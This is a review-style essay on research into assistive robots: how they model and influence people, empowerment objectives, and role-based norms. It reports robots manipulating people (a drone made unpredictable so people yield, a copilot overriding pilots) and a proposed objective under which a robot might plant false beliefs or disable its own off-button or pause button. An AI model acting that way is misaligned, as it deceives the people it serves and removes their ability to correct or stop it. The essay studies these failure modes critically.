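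Infante and colleagues offer economists a similar compromise, which they call regularisation. An adviser may simplify a client's inconsistent choices into a consistent set of preferences because the adviser's model needs one, as long as nobody claims that these are what the client truly wanted. A robot's designers could treat its estimate of how much someone minds closeness the same way, as a simplification their model needs. They would then have less reason to let the robot overrule the person based on that estimate.

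The defence covers many of the experiments so far, including the merging cars and the cooks in Overcooked. It is harder to apply to a household robot that does many jobs, because somebody has to combine the local rewards. Suppose the robot has one reward function for each job its owner gives it and tries to maximise the total over the day. If tidying typically earns it 10 points and cooking earns it 2, it has a reason to steer its owner into asking for tidying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Thornley, suggest giving the robot itself incomplete preferences. It would rank the different ways of tidying and the different ways of cooking, but would have no preference between a day of tidying and a day of cooking, so it would have no reason to influence which one its owner chose.

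## Can a robot respect a person's agency without guessing their reward?

A robot with a model of what a person wants can use it to influence what they do. For example, a self-driving car can edge into a human driver's lane and the driver will make room, because they would rather brake than crash. One might object to this even if the car's model of the driver were perfect. Con artists also take account of their victims' purposes, so doing that is not enough to respect someone's agency.

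*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* counts a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy and the person acts differently in response. Neither condition requires that the person benefit or know what is going on. In the experiments where drivers learned to ignore or avoid the robot car, its reward was the negative of the speed of the person's vehicle, minus 10 points for a collision, while the drivers earned points for making progress. The researchers treated the drivers' adaptation as a problem to solve, and one of their solutions was to make the robot harder to understand.

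They tried this with a drone that crossed a room while a person walked back and forth across its path, fetching blocks for a tower. The drone maximised

λ × H(φ) + (its total reward for crossing quickly without a collision),

where φ is the person's beliefs about what the drone is trying to do, H is the entropy of those beliefs, and λ is a weight. Suppose the person thinks the drone is either cautious or pushy. If they are 95 per cent sure it is cautious, H is 0.29 bits, and if they can't tell, H is 1 bit. The drone therefore scores more when it keeps them guessing. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Eleven people met this drone 25 times, and also met a drone with an ordinary best-response model 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them.

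In another study with 20 drivers, a car that planned around how people adapt still slowed them down after 30 encounters. The drivers found it harder to predict than the other cars and felt they had to change their driving more.

These robots model people more richly than the merging car does, because they represent how people learn. But the drone uses its model to keep people from exercising the kind of agency the drivers showed when they figured out what the earlier cars were doing.

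### Coordination and manipulation

An obvious reply is that people influence one another in the same way. Human drivers edge forward at merges too, and anyone who holds out a mug handle first chooses the other person's grip. A robot can't share a road or a kitchen without affecting what people do, and some of its influence is welcome. For example, the robot arm that covered a mug's handle saved people from twisting their wrists awkwardly.

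One way to separate coordination from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A driver who knows why a car is edging over may still let it in. The drone's method depends on the person not knowing when it will give way. This test isn't enough, because a threat also works on someone who understands it. The person also needs to be able to refuse without unacceptable consequences, so the merging car should drop back if the driver speeds up.

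A robot that passes both tests will probably lose some of its influence as people get to know it. This loss makes the robot less efficient but leaves people free to decide how often to let it influence them.

A designer could try to write these tests into the robot's own reward, for example as a penalty for reducing people's control. The robot would then need a measure of control, preferably one that doesn't require knowing what each person wants.

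### Counting what a person can bring about

Empowerment is such a measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens afterwards:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state some steps later, and H is entropy. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. If each action has only one possible outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in that many steps.

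*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that guesses their goal from their movements opens B. They can now stay put or go through B, which gives them two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment. Opening C as well gives them three, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Opening A or D too would add nothing. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore opens B and C, without having to work out which door the person wants.

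Empowerment depends on how much a person's own choices affect the outcome. If a moving walkway carried them through B or C at random, they could still end up in either place, but their empowerment would be zero. The unpredictable drone also does badly by this measure, because its random switching makes who crosses first depend less on what the person does.

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person was trying to reach.

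| Robot | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The robots that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new evidence, so both were stuck. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. But when a robot had a short list of goals that included the right one, inferring the goal got the person there in about half as many steps.

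Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the research on pilots' mistaken beliefs, with a software copilot that could override their commands but couldn't see the landing site. One version of the copilot earned extra reward for empowerment, which the researchers estimated by simulating ten random flights from each position and measuring how much the end points varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this version and 17 per cent with the version without that reward.

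But both copilots also earned a reward for landing, so their designers had already built in most of what the pilots wanted. It also isn't clear that the pilots felt more in control with the empowering copilot. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Some said the craft was steadier but they had less control over sideways movement. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't.

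### Helping in a kitchen and in a code editor

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea practical for larger problems. They dropped the maximum from the formula and measured how much the person's actions affect the future given how the person actually behaves. They call this effective empowerment. Their robot learns to estimate it from experience and maximises the total over time.

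They tried it in Overcooked with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The scores below are game rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowering robot did best in every kitchen. In one game, it followed its partner's lead by waiting for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, although a second pot was already nearly full. The results are weaker evidence against reward inference than they seem, because the reward-inference method didn't clearly beat random moves in any of the three kitchens. The study also had no human participants.

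*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tested a similar objective in a double-blind study of 18 people who wrote code with an AI assistant. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant than an ordinary one. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other. It had learned to complete only what it was confident the person would type next, which left the less predictable decisions to them. Participants may also have preferred it because it interrupted them less.

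Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment has something to do with what people want. If the robot looks far enough ahead, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward),

so raising empowerment raises the minimum reward that the theorem guarantees. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational with coefficient β. It also assumes that the person's reward is drawn evenly from a very wide range of possible rewards, and that every state is reachable. The average is over all those possible rewards, and someone who only ever wants coffee may do worse.

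Effective empowerment is also oddly low when people have settled aims. Someone who always takes door B because they want to go there has an effective empowerment of zero at that point. Their action is predictable, so observing it adds no information about where they will end up.

### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. A goal is a set of states the person might want to reach. If V(g) is the probability that they would reach goal g if they had it, their power is

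W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. The exponent makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

To calculate V(g), the robot needs to predict what a person with goal g would do. It assumes that they act partly from habit and partly by noisy rationality, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. So the robot still uses a reward function, a human model and β, but it doesn't try to infer which of the possible goals the person has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) states the assumption more generally, as a rule that predicts what people do given each goal they might have.

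This is a weaker role for rewards, and it avoids some earlier problems. The robot draws no conclusion about which drink the person loves, so it can't mistake a habit of taking tea for a love of tea. It also has a reason to account for human error. Suppose it can offer any number of drinks, k, and a person with β = 2 gets a reward of 1 for choosing the drink they want and 0 for any other. They choose correctly with probability e² / (e² + k − 1). With six drinks this is 60 per cent, and their power is 1.09 bits. With twenty it is 28 per cent, and their power falls to 0.65 bits. Their power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) drinks, which here is six. A robot that maximised Klyubin's measure would instead offer as many drinks as it could.

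But the robot can still get β wrong. If it assumes β = 3, it will offer 19 drinks. A person whose β is really 1 would then get the drink they wanted 13 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if they had only two choices.

People's mistakes also give the robot a reason to check its orders. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and cares slightly less about a goal with each step of delay. The robot does best to ask for confirmation once before it obeys. Asking more often would do more harm than good because of the added delays and mistaken answers.

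Unlike the drone, this robot has a reason to be predictable. It assumes that people plan for the worst thing it has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by committing to specific behaviour, for example by labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot trained on the 2025 measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside so that a person could pass. It did not know where the person wanted to go. Neither paper reports a test with real people.

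Still, the objective doesn't rule out manipulation. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. The robot would probably disable a button that would destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help. It would usually allow a pause button, but perhaps not if people depended on it heavily. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. But the false beliefs would fail the test of whether influence still works once people understand it.

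### When more options don't help

People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a new child limits a family's choice of holidays, but that an assistant shouldn't discourage anyone from having children for that reason. The householder who is trying to give up biscuits might ask the robot to lock them away. That removes an option, so a robot that only maximised options would refuse. Heitzig and Potham's robot could agree if it expected the biscuits to reduce the person's power later, but someone may want to give up biscuits for reasons that have nothing to do with power.

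Some evidence also suggests that people like giving up control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The paper treats this as a warning about training assistants on short-term satisfaction. That may be right, or some of those users may have had good reasons to hand over a decision, and a high rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

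Counting options also requires someone to decide which outcomes are different. A drawer with twenty spoons gives a person twenty outcomes if each spoon counts separately and one if any spoon will do. By the first count, unlocking the drawer gives them more options than unlocking the front door. The designer would presumably group the spoons together, but only because people don't care which one they get. Choosing the possible goals therefore involves judging what people want, much like choosing features for a reward function.

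Helping one person can leave another with fewer options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. It compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that moved at random. The bystander was less empowered with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage. The assistant's score doesn't count the bystander's lost options, so an assistant may clear a box from the user's path by pushing it into the bystander's.

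A robot could count everyone's power instead. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper combines individual powers I into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, which is one choice between two things, and ξ = 1. Then P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, the sum is at least 1, so P falls below zero however much power the other person gains. With three people, that protection fails. The robot would take away one person's last choice if the other two could each go from two options to more than four. Setting ξ = 2 protects a person's last choice against gains to three others, but not to arbitrarily many. Whoever sets ξ is deciding how much one person may lose for the sake of others.

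Sometimes a robot also has to know the goal. Clearing a path helps someone who can walk down it, but the assistant in the Minecraft study had to estimate which house the builder wanted before it could place missing blocks. A person with both hands full needs the right door opened quickly. Heitzig and Potham's robot would offer labelled buttons or follow spoken commands, which works if the person can say what they want. They also suggest a compromise in which the robot starts by keeping many options open and gradually gives more weight to the person's apparent goals as it learns. The robot would again have to infer goals, but an early mistake would do less harm.

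### Norms for the robot's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role: the standards for doing its task well if it has only one, or an ideal of good assistance if it is a general assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume a preference in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets people's values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm others on a person's behalf.

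Empowerment is one of several duties here, so the assistant can lock away the biscuits if its owner asks, and it has a reason not to push boxes into a bystander's path. The merging car could follow the norms that already govern human drivers, such as signalling, leaving room to brake, and dropping back if the other driver doesn't yield. These norms would allow it to edge over, but not to drive erratically so that other drivers give it more space.

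A robot could still maximise a reward function under this proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare an AI system's outputs during training usually judge how well it did a particular job, rather than what they would personally like as its users. A reward learned from those judgements describes good performance of the job. The robot would still need to learn what each person prefers, but it would use those preferences as information for doing its job well, not as instructions.

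The proposal leaves open who decides what the norms are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on them, and think it may often be right to give extra weight to those a system could harm most. But the stroke patient, her daughter and the company that supplies her care robot may disagree about when it should hold her arm. Existing norms can also be bad, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that learned from a badly run care home how to treat old people might learn to ignore what they say.

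A norm against manipulation also requires distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, and researchers who have studied robots that change people's preferences have not found a clear way to do so. A robot that follows norms still needs a model of the person. For example, a care robot with a norm against crowding people has to estimate how close each patient likes it to stand, and a reward weight on distance is a convenient way to record that.
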